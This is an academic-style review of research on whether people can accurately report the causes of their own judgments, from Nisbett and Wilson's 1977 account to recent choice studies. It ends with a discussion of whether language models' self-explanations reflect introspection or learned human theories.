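Nisbett and Wilson apply the same reasoning to research on experts. In a typical study, stockbrokers judged companies from indicators such as growth potential and earnings ratio. Researchers then used regression, a statistical method, to find the indicator weights that best reproduced each broker's judgments, and asked him how heavily he thought he had relied on each indicator. Similar studies tested clinical psychologists, who made judgments from personality test scores. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who reviewed these studies in 1971,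 emphasized the serious discrepancies between stated and actual weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost every study found some correspondence, because they knew of little other evidence that people could accurately report what influenced their judgments.

But the rules that experts learn could explain this. Suppose a broker says that he gave growth twice as much weight as earnings, and the regression shows that he is about right. If his training taught him to weigh them that way, he could have given the same answer before he saw a single company. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose causal-theory controls, which remove the accuracy that a self-report could owe to general beliefs. Researchers could ask the broker for his weights before he sees the companies. They could ask what weights he thinks the average broker uses, or an ideal one, or a particular colleague. Or they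 could simply ask what he was taught. The evidence for awareness is whatever his self-report adds:

$$\text{gain} = R^2_{\text{theory + self-report}} - R^2_{\text{theory alone}}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a broker's actual weights that the answers predict. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the gain would be small or zero. A broker's beliefs about the broker in the next office might predict his own weights as well as what he says about himself does.

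Asking about the average broker controls only for the beliefs brokers share. If this broker has his own theory, say that earnings are easy to manipulate and deserve little weight, his self-report could still add a lot. Asking him in advance also controls for his personal theory.

But asking in advance may also exclude real self-knowledge. A broker who decides to give growth double weight, and then deliberately does so, knows something about why he rated the companies as he did. Ericsson and Simon (1980) allow for this in *Verbal Reports as Data*, suggesting that some people may know the general procedure they are using and report it directly. Nisbett and Wilson would say that the broker is only remembering a rule. That is true of a broker who recites the rule and then judges by instinct, but it seems wrong about one who uses it. Both would give the same answer beforehand, so we can't use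 the control to tell them apart.

### How much five facts can show

Each correlation in the applicant study rests on only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact. The usual test of whether a correlation could be due to chance uses

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $n$ is the number of pairs. With five pairs, a correlation has to reach about .88 to meet the conventional standard, which is that a result at least that far from zero in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. The .89 for liking barely passes. The .84 for sympathy and the .77 for flexibility fail, with probabilities of about 7% and 13%.

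The low correlations are even less certain. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the .14 correlation for sympathy runs from about −.85 to .91, so participants could have been very good or very bad at explaining their sympathy ratings. "Literally nil" describes the result for the five facts in this study, but is too strong as a claim about how well people explain such ratings in general.

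This test treats the five facts as a sample of the facts the file might have contained. It doesn't measure how precisely the researchers knew the average report for each fact, which depends on the number of participants. So the match between reports and guesses could be quite reliable for these five facts and still not appear with five others. All four of these correlations were high, which also supports the shared-theory account. They aren't independent, since the same people judged the same facts, but it would be a strange coincidence for reports and guesses from unrelated sources to agree this well every time.

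The correlations of .94 and .98 for intelligence may be less impressive than they look. With five points, one extreme value can produce almost the whole correlation. If superb credentials raised the intelligence ratings a lot and the other facts hardly mattered, anyone who knew that good students tend to be intelligent would get a correlation close to 1.

### What the participants were answering

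In the first major reply, *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) argued that no result could refute the theory, because a correct report can be attributed to the participant's good theory and a wrong one to a bad theory. MacCoun (1983) reviewed the early criticism in a master's thesis, *In Search of Introspection*, and considered this a flaw, but not a fatal one if researchers specify in advance what counts as a plausible cause. Nisbett and Bellows partly did so in the applicant study by predicting that the intelligence reports would be the accurate ones. However, they relied on their own sense of the culture's beliefs about intelligence, which they could have measured first.

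Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them impossible for participants to observe. In the applicant study, the effect of the coffee is a difference between two groups of people, and no participant saw both groups. A participant who is asked "How did the coffee influence how much you liked her?" may remember wincing when she read about the accident and answer that it made her like the applicant less. She may well have winced, but the accident may also have made an otherwise intimidating applicant seem more human, so that the participant ended up liking her more. The researchers score her answer as a prediction about group averages, although she was describing her reaction at one moment.

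This criticism of the scoring is fair. But participants are still wrong if they conclude that they would have liked the applicant better without the coffee, just as the shoppers were wrong to deny the effect of position.

In their 1980 book, Nisbett and Lee Ross narrowed the question to whether a person knows that a particular response depends on a particular feature of the situation. They left aside whether she can observe a process. This avoids the problem of where content ends and process begins, which the psychologist Peter White also raised that year.

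Another concern was that participants might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and incomplete. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's own data don't hold up once one considers demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest which answer is expected. Psychologists already checked for such cues by describing an experiment to people who weren't in it and asking how they would respond. If their answers matched those of real participants, the participants might have been saying what the situation seemed to call for. Nisbett and Wilson used almost the same comparison but took matching answers as evidence that participants had no access to their own minds. Adair and Spinner concluded that the test was confounded, because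 matching answers have at least two explanations.

The objection seems right about the match. A participant who has just read a long file and has to answer up to 20 questions about influences may give sensible-sounding answers because that is easier than trying to remember. MacCoun raises a similar possibility. In that case, the applicant study would show what people do when asked for reasons, but not what they could do if they tried harder. The shared-theory account is mainly a claim about what people do, so the objection doesn't undermine it, but it does remove some of the support for the stronger claim that people have little or no access to the causes of their judgments.

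### Attention and timing

In a more constructive reply, Ericsson and Simon argued that verbal reports are data like any other, and that researchers need a theory of how people produce them. In their theory, people can reliably report what they are paying attention to, which is briefly available in short-term memory. They report it best by thinking aloud during a task. Afterward, they can report only what they stored and can still retrieve. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

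This theory predicts the applicant results. Few people reading a file would notice how much a car accident was changing their opinion of someone's flexibility, so a participant asked about it later has nothing to retrieve. Ericsson and Simon accept that in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people questioned afterward about their motives did no better than observers. But they disagree with Nisbett and Wilson about what follows, because they think researchers can get good answers by asking other questions at other times.

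They illustrate the difference with a person who has solved a problem. If a researcher asks whether he broke it into smaller goals and he says yes, his answer proves little, because he could give it without remembering anything. If he immediately describes a specific goal that was relevant to the problem and fits other evidence of how he solved it, he probably remembers it. Participants in the applicant study could only mark a point on a scale, so they could not give the more convincing kind of answer.

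Ericsson and Simon's theory has a weakness like the one Smith and Miller found in the original. It can't fail if researchers decide that a person didn't attend to something only because she reported it wrongly. They need independent evidence of attention. MacCoun tried to control attention directly. He had people evaluate 32 others from lists of traits, and told a third of them to think aloud and another third to attend carefully. Their reports about what had influenced them were accurate to a significant degree, but no more so than those of people given no special instructions. Waiting a week before asking didn't make a significant difference either. These results are some evidence against the idea that people report wrongly because they weren't paying attention. But MacCoun asked about the evaluations as a whole, and Ericsson and Simon warn that general questions about many trials lead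 people to piece together an answer.

A later experiment suggests that attention can improve accuracy for a different reason. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the applicant study with 96 business students in France. They varied only the credentials, the coffee and the accident, but kept the four kinds of judgment, so there were 12 true effects to compare with 12 average reports. Half of the students had to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half had to memorize as many details as they could.

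Reports and true effects correlated only .25, which was not significant, among students who formed an impression, and .97 among those who memorized the file. The two groups gave similar reports, which correlated .85 with each other, but the facts affected their judgments differently. The higher correlation is therefore not good evidence that memorizing gave people better access to their reasons. The spilled coffee affected the ratings when students were forming an impression, generally in the applicant's favor, but had no significant effect when they were memorizing. The accident also affected the two groups differently, though the evidence for that is weaker.

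Beauvois and Cambon attribute this to what people do while they read. People who are forming an impression draw conclusions as they go, and they remember these but may lose track of the facts behind them. People who are memorizing draw few conclusions, so when they unexpectedly have to rate the applicant, they use their causal theories to turn the facts they memorized into a rating. Their explanations of the rating are accurate because they use the same theories to explain it.

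In support of this explanation, the reports of students who had formed an impression correlated .85 with the true effects in the memorizing group. These students described the causes of other people's judgments much better than the causes of their own. The 12 effects come from only three facts, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the study had no separate observers. Still, it shows that self-reports can become almost perfectly accurate when judgments come to follow the theory people would have cited anyway, without any sign that people have learned to look inward.

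### Averages and individuals

By the late 1980s, the debate had largely stalled. White concluded in 1987 that the original proposal was "at present untestable," because nobody could establish how much introspection contributed to a report, and accurate reports don't necessarily come from introspection. A simpler hypothesis remained, that information about what goes on in a person's mind between the situation and the response doesn't make her explanation more accurate. White judged the tests of this hypothesis inconclusive and expected little from refining them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, agree that it is extremely hard to separate everything that can influence a report in this kind of experiment. They cite White's work and a 1985 chapter in which Wilson and Stone revisited the limits of self-knowledge. They also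 note that other publications had cited Nisbett and Wilson 2,633 times by May 2006, but no systematic research program was continuing the experiments.

White's pessimism is justified if the aim is to detect introspection itself. The simpler hypothesis is easier to test, and one problem with the applicant study turned out to be fixable. Nisbett and Bellows averaged all participants' reports and compared them with average effects, which can hide a lot of self-knowledge. Suppose half of the participants like an applicant two points more if she is attractive, the other half like her two points less, and everyone correctly reports their own effect. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the analysis would find no effect that anyone could have known about.

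Smith and Miller obtained the original data and checked, for each fact, whether the individual participants who said it raised their rating had actually given higher ratings than average. They found small but significant correlations, which they took as clear evidence of introspective access.

That conclusion goes too far. A participant knows when she has just given the applicant a very high likability rating. When someone asks whether the applicant's looks raised the rating, she can reason that something must have, and say yes. This is self-inference, and an observer who saw her rating could make the same inference. The observers in the applicant study saw no ratings, so the study can't separate self-inference from introspection. The reanalysis does show that participants' reports contained some information about themselves as individuals, which wasn't visible in the averages.

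A more basic limit is that each participant read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how she would have rated the same applicant without the coffee. Several critics thought it unreasonable to expect her to know, since the researchers themselves could detect the effect only by comparing groups. They preferred studies in which each person judges many cases with varying facts. White ran such a study in 1980 and found that people's reports were more accurate in some respects right after a judgment than a week later. When he averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the difference disappeared.

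Nisbett and Ross replied that someone who judges many cases can see her own ratings change, and may learn from her behavior what she could not have learned by introspection. They also thought the original design was closer to ordinary experience. A student knows a warm teacher or a cold one, and never meets two who are otherwise identical, so "life itself has a between design." MacCoun answered that no experiment could meet such a strict standard of realism, and that psychologists routinely accept studies in which each person sees several versions. Both sides have a point, because judging many cases gives researchers a much better measure of what influences a person, but also gives her the same evidence.

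## Moods, homes and films: testing one person at a time

Averages like those in the applicant study can hide what individuals know about themselves and make outsiders look better informed than they are. If one renter cares only about size and another only about quiet, an outsider who guesses that renters care moderately about both will match the average but be wrong about each renter.

To compare a person's report with her own choices, researchers need enough of her judgments to estimate her attribute weights, or how much each feature counts when she chooses. They can then correlate these with the weights she reports, before averaging the results across people. She may have learned her weights by watching herself choose, so a fair test also has to allow for how well an outsider could have worked them out by watching her.

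### Five weeks of moods

MacCoun describes an early study of individuals in which Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, each woman estimated how much each factor had affected her mood. Weiss and Brown calculated the actual weights by regression and found that they differed greatly from the women's estimates. A group of observers gave almost the same weights as the women had.

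MacCoun points out that the researchers were scoring statements about causes against correlations, since a diary can show that bad moods and bad weather go together but not that one causes the other. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982), in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood*, avoided this problem by asking about prediction instead. College students rated their moods daily for five weeks and recorded factors such as how well they had slept. They then estimated how well each factor had predicted their mood. Other students, who knew nothing about the first group, guessed how closely the same factors are related to mood on average.

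The diarists had some idea of what predicted their moods but made several errors, and the strangers' guesses closely matched their answers. In a talk to the Association for Psychological Science (APS), reported in APS's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, Wilson said that people have privileged information that helps them understand themselves, but "it doesn't seem to give us much advantage over strangers."

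The result is striking because the diarists had lived through the five weeks and written them down, but introspection could not have answered the question they faced. To know whether sleep predicts her mood, a student has to compare her moods after good and bad nights over 35 days. She could know each morning why she felt gloomy and still get that comparison wrong. The study is good evidence that people answer from common belief when the alternative is a statistical calculation they haven't done, but weaker evidence about whether they can explain a single mood or choice at the time.

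### Subtracting what outsiders know

In another 1982 study, Kraut and Lewis warned participants in advance that they would have to report what influenced their judgments. According to MacCoun, the influences they reported correlated .42 with the real ones. Kraut and Lewis also asked outsiders how much influence they would expect each factor to have, and removed the part of the agreement that these expectations could explain. The usual formula for such a partial correlation is

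$$r_{RA \cdot O} = \frac{r_{RA} - r_{RO}\,r_{AO}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RO}^2)(1 - r_{AO}^2)}}$$

where $R$ stands for the participants' reports, $A$ for the actual influences and $O$ for the outsiders' expectations. If reports match the actual influences only because both match what outsiders expect, the top of the fraction is zero. Kraut and Lewis got .15, which MacCoun calls weak but reliable. Squaring the correlations gives a sense of the drop. The reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in actual influences, but for only about 2% of the variation that the outsiders' expectations left unexplained.

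This is a causal-theory control, and the gain is about as small as Nisbett and Wilson suspected. The subtraction can underestimate introspection, because a participant who knew from the inside that someone's looks had swayed her gets no credit if outsiders also expect looks to sway people. It can also overestimate introspection, because the outsiders had not seen her judgments, so the remaining .15 could be self-inference.

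Peter Wright and Peter Rip used observers who knew the participants well. High school juniors and their parents each ranked 32 hypothetical colleges that varied in five ways. They then rated how desirable each feature had been to them, and estimated the ratings of the other two members of the family. Self-reports were more accurate, accounting for 40% more variance than relatives' estimates. Because the relatives knew each other well and had ranked the same colleges, this is better evidence of privileged access than a comparison with strangers would be. But participants had also observed themselves making their own rankings, and may have inferred their ratings from that.

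MacCoun paired each observer with a participant who had rated how much she would like 32 people described on cards. The observer read the same cards, saw the ratings and heard the participant on tape. Across participants and observers, reported and actual influences correlated .35 on average, and participants were not reliably more accurate than observers. But each group had only 5 to 11 people and each correlation used only five traits, so MacCoun could easily have missed a real difference. His participants also had similar tastes. They preferred attractive people and outgoing people, each by about one point on a nine-point scale. MacCoun suggests that observers may have relied on their own reactions to the cards, which works well when people react similarly.

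Evidence that had seemed to favor introspection also weakened. White had reported in 1980 that people explain a judgment somewhat more accurately right afterward than a week later. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed his data and found no evidence that remembering the process made the explanations more accurate.

### A hundred choices

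Much of this research used small groups of students and assumed that everyone combines the features of an option in the same way. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to correct both problems in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. For each of five studies, they recruited 300 people online, matched to the U.S. population by age, race and gender. After excluding people who failed checks of attention, comprehension or consistency, they had 1,144 participants.

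In three of the studies, 723 people made choices and then explained them. On each of 100 trials, a participant saw a table that described two options by nine attributes, and had to wait seven seconds before picking one. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real movies, with attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography taken from a database of user ratings. To give the movie choices a real consequence, the researchers had each participant watch the trailer for one of their chosen movies. In all three studies, the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would later have to explain it.

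Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to completely. They also checked off the attributes that had mattered to them, picked the most important one, and said whether they preferred more or less of each. Finally, they said whether they had used each of three shortcuts, which the researchers described in ordinary language.

To find out how each person had really chosen, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to her 100 choices. In the most complete model, she gives each option a value by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results, and tends to pick the option with the higher value:

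$$V(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,x_i(A) \qquad\qquad P(\text{pick } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[V(A) - V(B)]}}$$

Here $x_i(A)$ is option $A$'s score on attribute $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute, from −1 to 1, and $\beta$ is how consistently she follows the values. If $\beta$ is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option.

The shortcuts simplify this sum. A person may go by one attribute and ignore the rest. She may give equal weight to every attribute she considers. Or she may look only at which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Some of these can be combined, giving six possible rules including the full sum.

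Different rules can lead to different choices, so a person's choices can be used to infer which rule she follows. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of .75 and the kitchen a weight of .20. Home A scores .9 for size and .1 for its kitchen, and Home B scores .4 and .8. If she adds the weighted scores, A is worth .695 and B is worth .46, so she takes A. If she weighed the two attributes equally, A would be worth 1.0 and B 1.2, so she would take B. One choice is weak evidence of her rule, but a hundred choices include many where the rules disagree. When the researchers simulated choosers whose rules they knew, the procedure identified the correct shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

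Only 40% of the real participants used the full sum. Earlier studies assumed that everyone did, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption probably led researchers to misjudge how much people know about their choices.

### Choosers and their observers

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
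| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| The same, for the three most heavily weighted attributes | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| People who described their rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The first row of correlations slightly overstates how accurately people reported their weights. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and they could get a nearly perfect correlation just by naming it. Others could raise their correlations by knowing which attributes they had ignored. But the correlations fall only modestly when the single-attribute choosers are excluded, and they remain substantial for the attributes that mattered most. The reported weights were also close in size to the fitted weights. For homes, the two differed by an average of .12 or .13 on a scale from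 −1 to 1.

People knew less about their rules. They got the right rule two to three times as often as the one time in six expected from guessing, but more than half still got some part of it wrong.

To test how much of this an outsider could work out, Morris and colleagues recruited observers and paired each with one earlier participant. The observer saw the same 100 pairs of options, learned which one the participant had picked each time, and had to click on it before continuing. The observer then answered the same questions about the participant. The researchers paid observers according to their accuracy, but had not paid the earlier participants for accuracy. They analyzed 212 observers of choices between homes and 209 of choices between movies.

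The choosers' average correlation was .80 for homes and .57 for movies, compared with about .63 and .32 for the observers. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in weights as the observers' reports for homes, and five times as much for movies. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to describe the rule correctly, but this evidence is less solid because several of the differences only just reached statistical significance, and one for movies did not.

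The fitted weights, which serve as the truth in this experiment, came from the choices alone, so an observer with a perfect memory and a computer could have outdone every chooser. The result therefore doesn't show that the choosers had information that wasn't in their choices. But the choosers did better than observers who had seen the same evidence and had a financial reason to study it, which suggests that the choosers had an easier way to get the answer than working it out from a hundred choices.

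That easier way need not be introspection. For example, a renter may know that she has hated small apartments ever since she lived in one, while her observer doesn't know this. If people were relying on past experience, those who had rented more homes or watched more movies should have been more accurate, but Morris and colleagues found that they weren't. If people were relying on theories common among people like themselves, observers of a similar age and background should have done better than other observers, but similarity explained only about 1% of the differences in observers' accuracy.

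These checks make it less likely that private beliefs explain the whole advantage, but they are indirect. Two people of the same age, race and income can disagree about small apartments, and someone may learn as much about her tastes from one bad apartment as from ten. Morris and colleagues agree that their data don't rule out such explanations. Asking people for their weights before they saw any homes, a causal-theory control of the kind Nisbett and Wilson proposed, would have helped. It would also have shown how many people did what they had planned to do.

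People varied widely around these averages, with some describing their choices of home almost perfectly and others doing worse than chance. Neither tests of attention and reasoning nor participants' ratings of their own self-insight reliably predicted accuracy. Part of the variation may be noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes.

### What decision scientists expected

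Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 people who worked or had trained in decision science and had not heard of the task, and asked them to predict the results. The average prediction for the correlation between reported and fitted weights was .44, about half the real figure. Only three people predicted .80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of .32. But the average prediction for the share of participants who would describe their rule correctly was 36%, almost exactly right.

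The forecasters knew that the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, so the forecasters had not simply imagined a harder task. Their predictions are not evidence about how introspection works, but they suggest that decades of research on people's failure to recognize their own reasons had made specialists too pessimistic, at least about choices like these.

### Nine attributes and a shelf

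The home studies nearly meet the conditions under which Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate explanations. The table listed every attribute, and a renter might sensibly care about each one, so high accuracy is compatible with the 1977 account. The participants' advantage over observers is harder to reconcile with it, because Nisbett and Wilson thought private facts would rarely give people such an advantage. Morris and colleagues found it in a broad sample of adults making a common kind of choice, compared with observers who had far more information than a one-line summary.

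A defender of the 1977 account could say that many participants were only remembering a plan, like the broker who decides in advance to give growth double weight. This may well be true of many of the people who chose on a single attribute. It is less convincing for people who combined several, since few people would plan to weigh kitchens a quarter as much as size. And if people make a large share of their ordinary choices by following their own plans, they know a good deal more about their reasons than the 1977 examples suggest.

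The experiments don't show whether people would notice an influence like the position of the stockings. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two homes on every trial, but never asked whether the order had mattered. They also excluded anyone who picked the option on the same side more than 80% of the time. This sensibly removes people who were clicking without reading, but it would also remove anyone whose choices depended almost entirely on position.

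Wright and Rip came closer to testing this in a second experiment with colleges. They led some participants to rely heavily on factors that people usually ignore. These participants tended to explain their judgments less accurately than those who had relied on the factors people are supposed to care about, as the shared-theory account predicts. Yet participants asked to recall their judgments accurately still did better than observers, so conventional theories don't seem to have been the only source of their explanations.

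Morris and colleagues propose a sharper version of this test. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes in ways that would be hard to guess. If people could report such a change in themselves, neither a shared theory nor a personal one would easily explain how they did it. Researchers have since tried something similar with language models by training them to have preferences that no one would expect.

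Ordinary choices may also be harder to explain than the ones in these experiments. Homes don't usually come with a table of nine attributes, and Morris and colleagues think an influence may be less accessible when nothing spells it out. People may also prefer not to know about some influences. A director who hires Tim over Arya has a reason to overlook the effect of bias, while a renter has no such reason to overlook how much she cares about kitchens.

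### Inattention and training

People who fail to notice an influence on their judgments may still be able to notice it. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) compares such failures to lapses in vision. People can't see a word flashed on a screen for ten milliseconds behind a distracting pattern, however hard they try, because the signal is too weak. But they also miss things they would easily have seen if they had been paying attention, such as a gorilla that walks through a scene while they are watching something else, or a clown on a unicycle who crosses their path while they are on the phone. Morris suggests that people miss some of the mental steps behind their judgments and choices in this second way, and calls this hypothesis internal inattentional blindness.

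For example, someone who wonders how common homicide is may try to think of cases and base her estimate on how easily they come to mind. She may not notice that she is doing this, but Morris thinks she could if she paid attention to it. He doesn't think she could observe how her memory finds each case, because people can probably attend only to the larger steps of a process. The person who can't say how she recalled her mother's maiden name probably still couldn't, however much she practiced.

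The same distinction might apply to the 1977 studies. If the shoppers kept each new pair of stockings that seemed no worse than the last, an attentive shopper might have noticed herself doing it. But a student who thought of Tide after memorizing "ocean-moon" probably could not have noticed the word pair making Tide more likely to come to mind.

Morris leaves open whether people are unaware of the steps they miss or are dimly aware of them and then forget. The second possibility would be close to Ericsson and Simon's view that people can't report what they never stored. In either case, people could learn to do better.

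Morris says there is a lot of indirect evidence for the hypothesis but very little direct evidence. Much of the indirect evidence comes from therapy. Cognitive behavioral therapists teach patients to notice automatic thoughts that affect their moods and choices. Aaron Beck, who developed the approach, wrote that his patients were barely aware of these thoughts until he directed their attention to them. But a therapist who tells a patient that automatic thoughts cause her low moods also gives her a causal theory. When she later reports such a thought, she may have noticed it, or she may be using the theory to explain her mood.

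MacCoun's instruction to attend carefully was a more direct test. Accuracy correlations were about .13 higher among participants who received it. The difference was not statistically reliable, but a single instruction is a very weak form of training. Every participant in the home and movie studies received a similar instruction, so those studies can't show whether it helped.

MacCoun also suggested a stronger method in 1983. Researchers could train people by telling them immediately how accurate each report was, until they could report accurately even while busy with something else. He thought that judges, generals and doctors might benefit. But feedback also teaches people facts about themselves. A doctor who hears twenty times that she gives too much weight to a patient's age can say so the next time without looking inward. To rule this out, researchers would have to test her on a kind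 of judgment for which she had received no feedback.

Morris and colleagues argue that if guiding people's attention inward made their reports more accurate, inference and causal theories could not easily explain the improvement. That holds only if paying attention leaves the choice unchanged. Memorizing the file changed how Beauvois and Cambon's students rated the applicant, and a renter who watches herself choose may similarly start to follow a simple rule that she can easily describe. Researchers could check whether she still chose homes in the same way by fitting her weights before and after the training.

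## The argument that language models explain themselves in the same way

Language models learn to explain choices from people who, if Nisbett and Wilson are right, mostly explain their own choices by theory. This suggests that models explain themselves by theory too. The argument has four steps:

1. The text used for training contains an enormous number of explanations that people gave for their own behavior.
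2. To predict those explanations, a model has to learn what people say causes choices.
3. The reasons that moved those people are not in the model's activations, so training on their text never directly rewards the model for reporting what moved the model itself.
4. So when a user asks a model why it chose something, it will give the answer that a typical agent would give.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) endorses Advait Sarkar's similar argument that a model produces its explanations through the same process as its predictions, without any information about that process.

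### What training rewards

Few dispute the claim about the training text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that human examples of introspection give models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents," whether or not they are introspective. But the text also contains novels, court reports and psychology papers, including papers about how shoppers explained their choice of stockings. A model may therefore have learned better theories of why people make choices than the typical shopper holds, though it may not use them when a user asks about its own choice.

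Prediction rewards learning what people say, including their mistakes, but it also rewards attention to the individual. A reviewer who has complained about noise for three paragraphs will probably cite noise when she explains why she moved out. The answer to predict is the one typical of someone with her history, so the argument implies that a model's explanations would mix shared theory with self-inference.

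The claim about reward is less secure. Suppose a novel describes a woman who can't stand noise. She takes the quieter of two apartments, and her sister asks why. Activations that represent her dislike of noise help a model predict which apartment she takes, and using them again helps it predict her answer. If the model learned to reuse activations in this way, it might do the same when explaining a choice of its own, and its explanation would then draw on something that had shaped the choice. Training on human text could therefore reward self-knowledge indirectly. But such training doesn't require self-knowledge, because the model could also work out the woman's answer from the earlier pages.

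Even if the first three steps are right, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because different mechanisms can produce the same rewarded answers. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report numbers from their own activations, such as how strongly one unit responded to one word. After ordinary training on correct answers, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. But when the researchers replaced a value while the model was running, the reports often didn't match the new value. For units in later layers, they were no better than chance unless the word came right before the question. A unit's response depends on the text, so the models had apparently learned to infer the value from the text instead of reading it from their activations.

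The researchers then trained models to reduce a different total error:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

The first two terms measure the error in reporting natural and replaced values, and the third measures how far the model's ordinary predictions have moved from the original model's. The weights $w$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms. After this training, the reports mostly followed the replaced values and were about as accurate as before for natural ones. The skill carried over to other positions in the text, but not to units or layers left out of training.

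A single unit's response is very different from a reason for a choice. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can report accurately without reading its own state, and that a model which has learned to do so can often learn to read it.

The training that turns a model into an assistant could make its explanations more or less faithful. People who rate explanations reward the ones they find convincing. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and elegant, and those that are likely to be true, and argues that models learn to produce the lovely ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this. When prompts told models to find evidence-like words first, their explanations looked more like human ones but were less faithful. Training might not have the same effect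 as prompting.

Developers can also reward faithfulness directly. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training models on one-word explanations made more of their explanations faithful, even when they could later use several words. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behavior in altered situations. The training changed how the models behaved, while the answers they were trained on stayed fixed. The models came to describe their new behavior better than the behavior in those answers. Memorizing the answers would not produce this result, but a single change in the weights might have shifted both the behavior and the description without either depending on the other.

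### Which typical agent?

The argument also doesn't specify who the typical agent is, though the most obvious candidate is a person. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times," which a poet might do but Gemini can't. They conclude that the account most likely imitates human self-reports.

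A model might also explain its choices as an ideal reasoner would. Developers train assistants on worked solutions, and people tend to prefer well-argued answers, so a model may learn to cite whatever best supports its choice. It would then resemble Bortolotti's shopper Swati, who takes "why?" as a request for a justification.

The typical agent may also be the assistant character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the resulting model as good at predicting what this character might say. On this view, the relevant theory is about how AI assistants behave. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting reports "self-narration" and notes that a model can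 learn the conventions of self-narration from text written by earlier AI systems as well as by people.

Suppose a model picks a Thai restaurant only because the user listed it first. Explaining the same choice, a typical person would say that she was in the mood for curry, an ideal reasoner would say that the restaurant has the best reviews for its price, and an assistant would say that it seemed to suit the user's tastes. All three explanations would be wrong about the model, but in different ways. Researchers therefore need to specify which kind of agent they count as typical before they see a model's explanations. Otherwise, they could match almost any mistaken explanation to some kind of agent.

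In the assistant version, however, predicting what the Assistant would say may be a good way to find the real cause of a choice, if the Assistant character also makes the choice and its traits determine it.

### The common-source problem

A language model may learn to make choices and to explain them from the same text. If its choices imitate typical human choices, the explanations people typically give will fit them, even if the model has no access to its own reasons.

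Suppose that two models choose apartments, and that each explains itself by reciting what renters usually say they care about. Model A learned to choose as renters do. Someone has trained Model B to care mostly about kitchens. These are invented attribute weights, as percentages:

| | Size | Quiet | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both models report | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| What moves Model A | 55 | 35 | 10 |
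| What moves Model B | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Models A and B produced their reports in exactly the same way, but Model A's report correlates .98 with its actual weights, while Model B's correlates −.97. Anyone who tested only Model A would conclude that it had introspective access to those weights.

The same problem affected the intelligence ratings in the job applicant study, where observers with one-line summaries did as well as the participants. It may be worse for models, because they learn about human choices largely from what people write about them, and writers often omit influences that don't fit their theories. A model that learned to shop from shoppers' accounts might follow the shared theory more closely than shoppers do, which would make its explanations more accurate than theirs for reasons unrelated to introspection.

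*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) may be an example. Six models had to identify the answer that a teenager had written, and explained themselves after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114, admitting, for example, that it had treated enthusiasm about sports as a sign of adolescence. But it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the answers blind in separate sessions. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as a kind of plausible text than as a report of the process behind the judgment.

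DeepSeek V4's explanations may still have been correct, since the study also describes it as the model most strongly influenced by the bias it named. But they are poor evidence that the model had introspective access, because anyone who saw the wrong guess and the true author could have suspected a stereotype.

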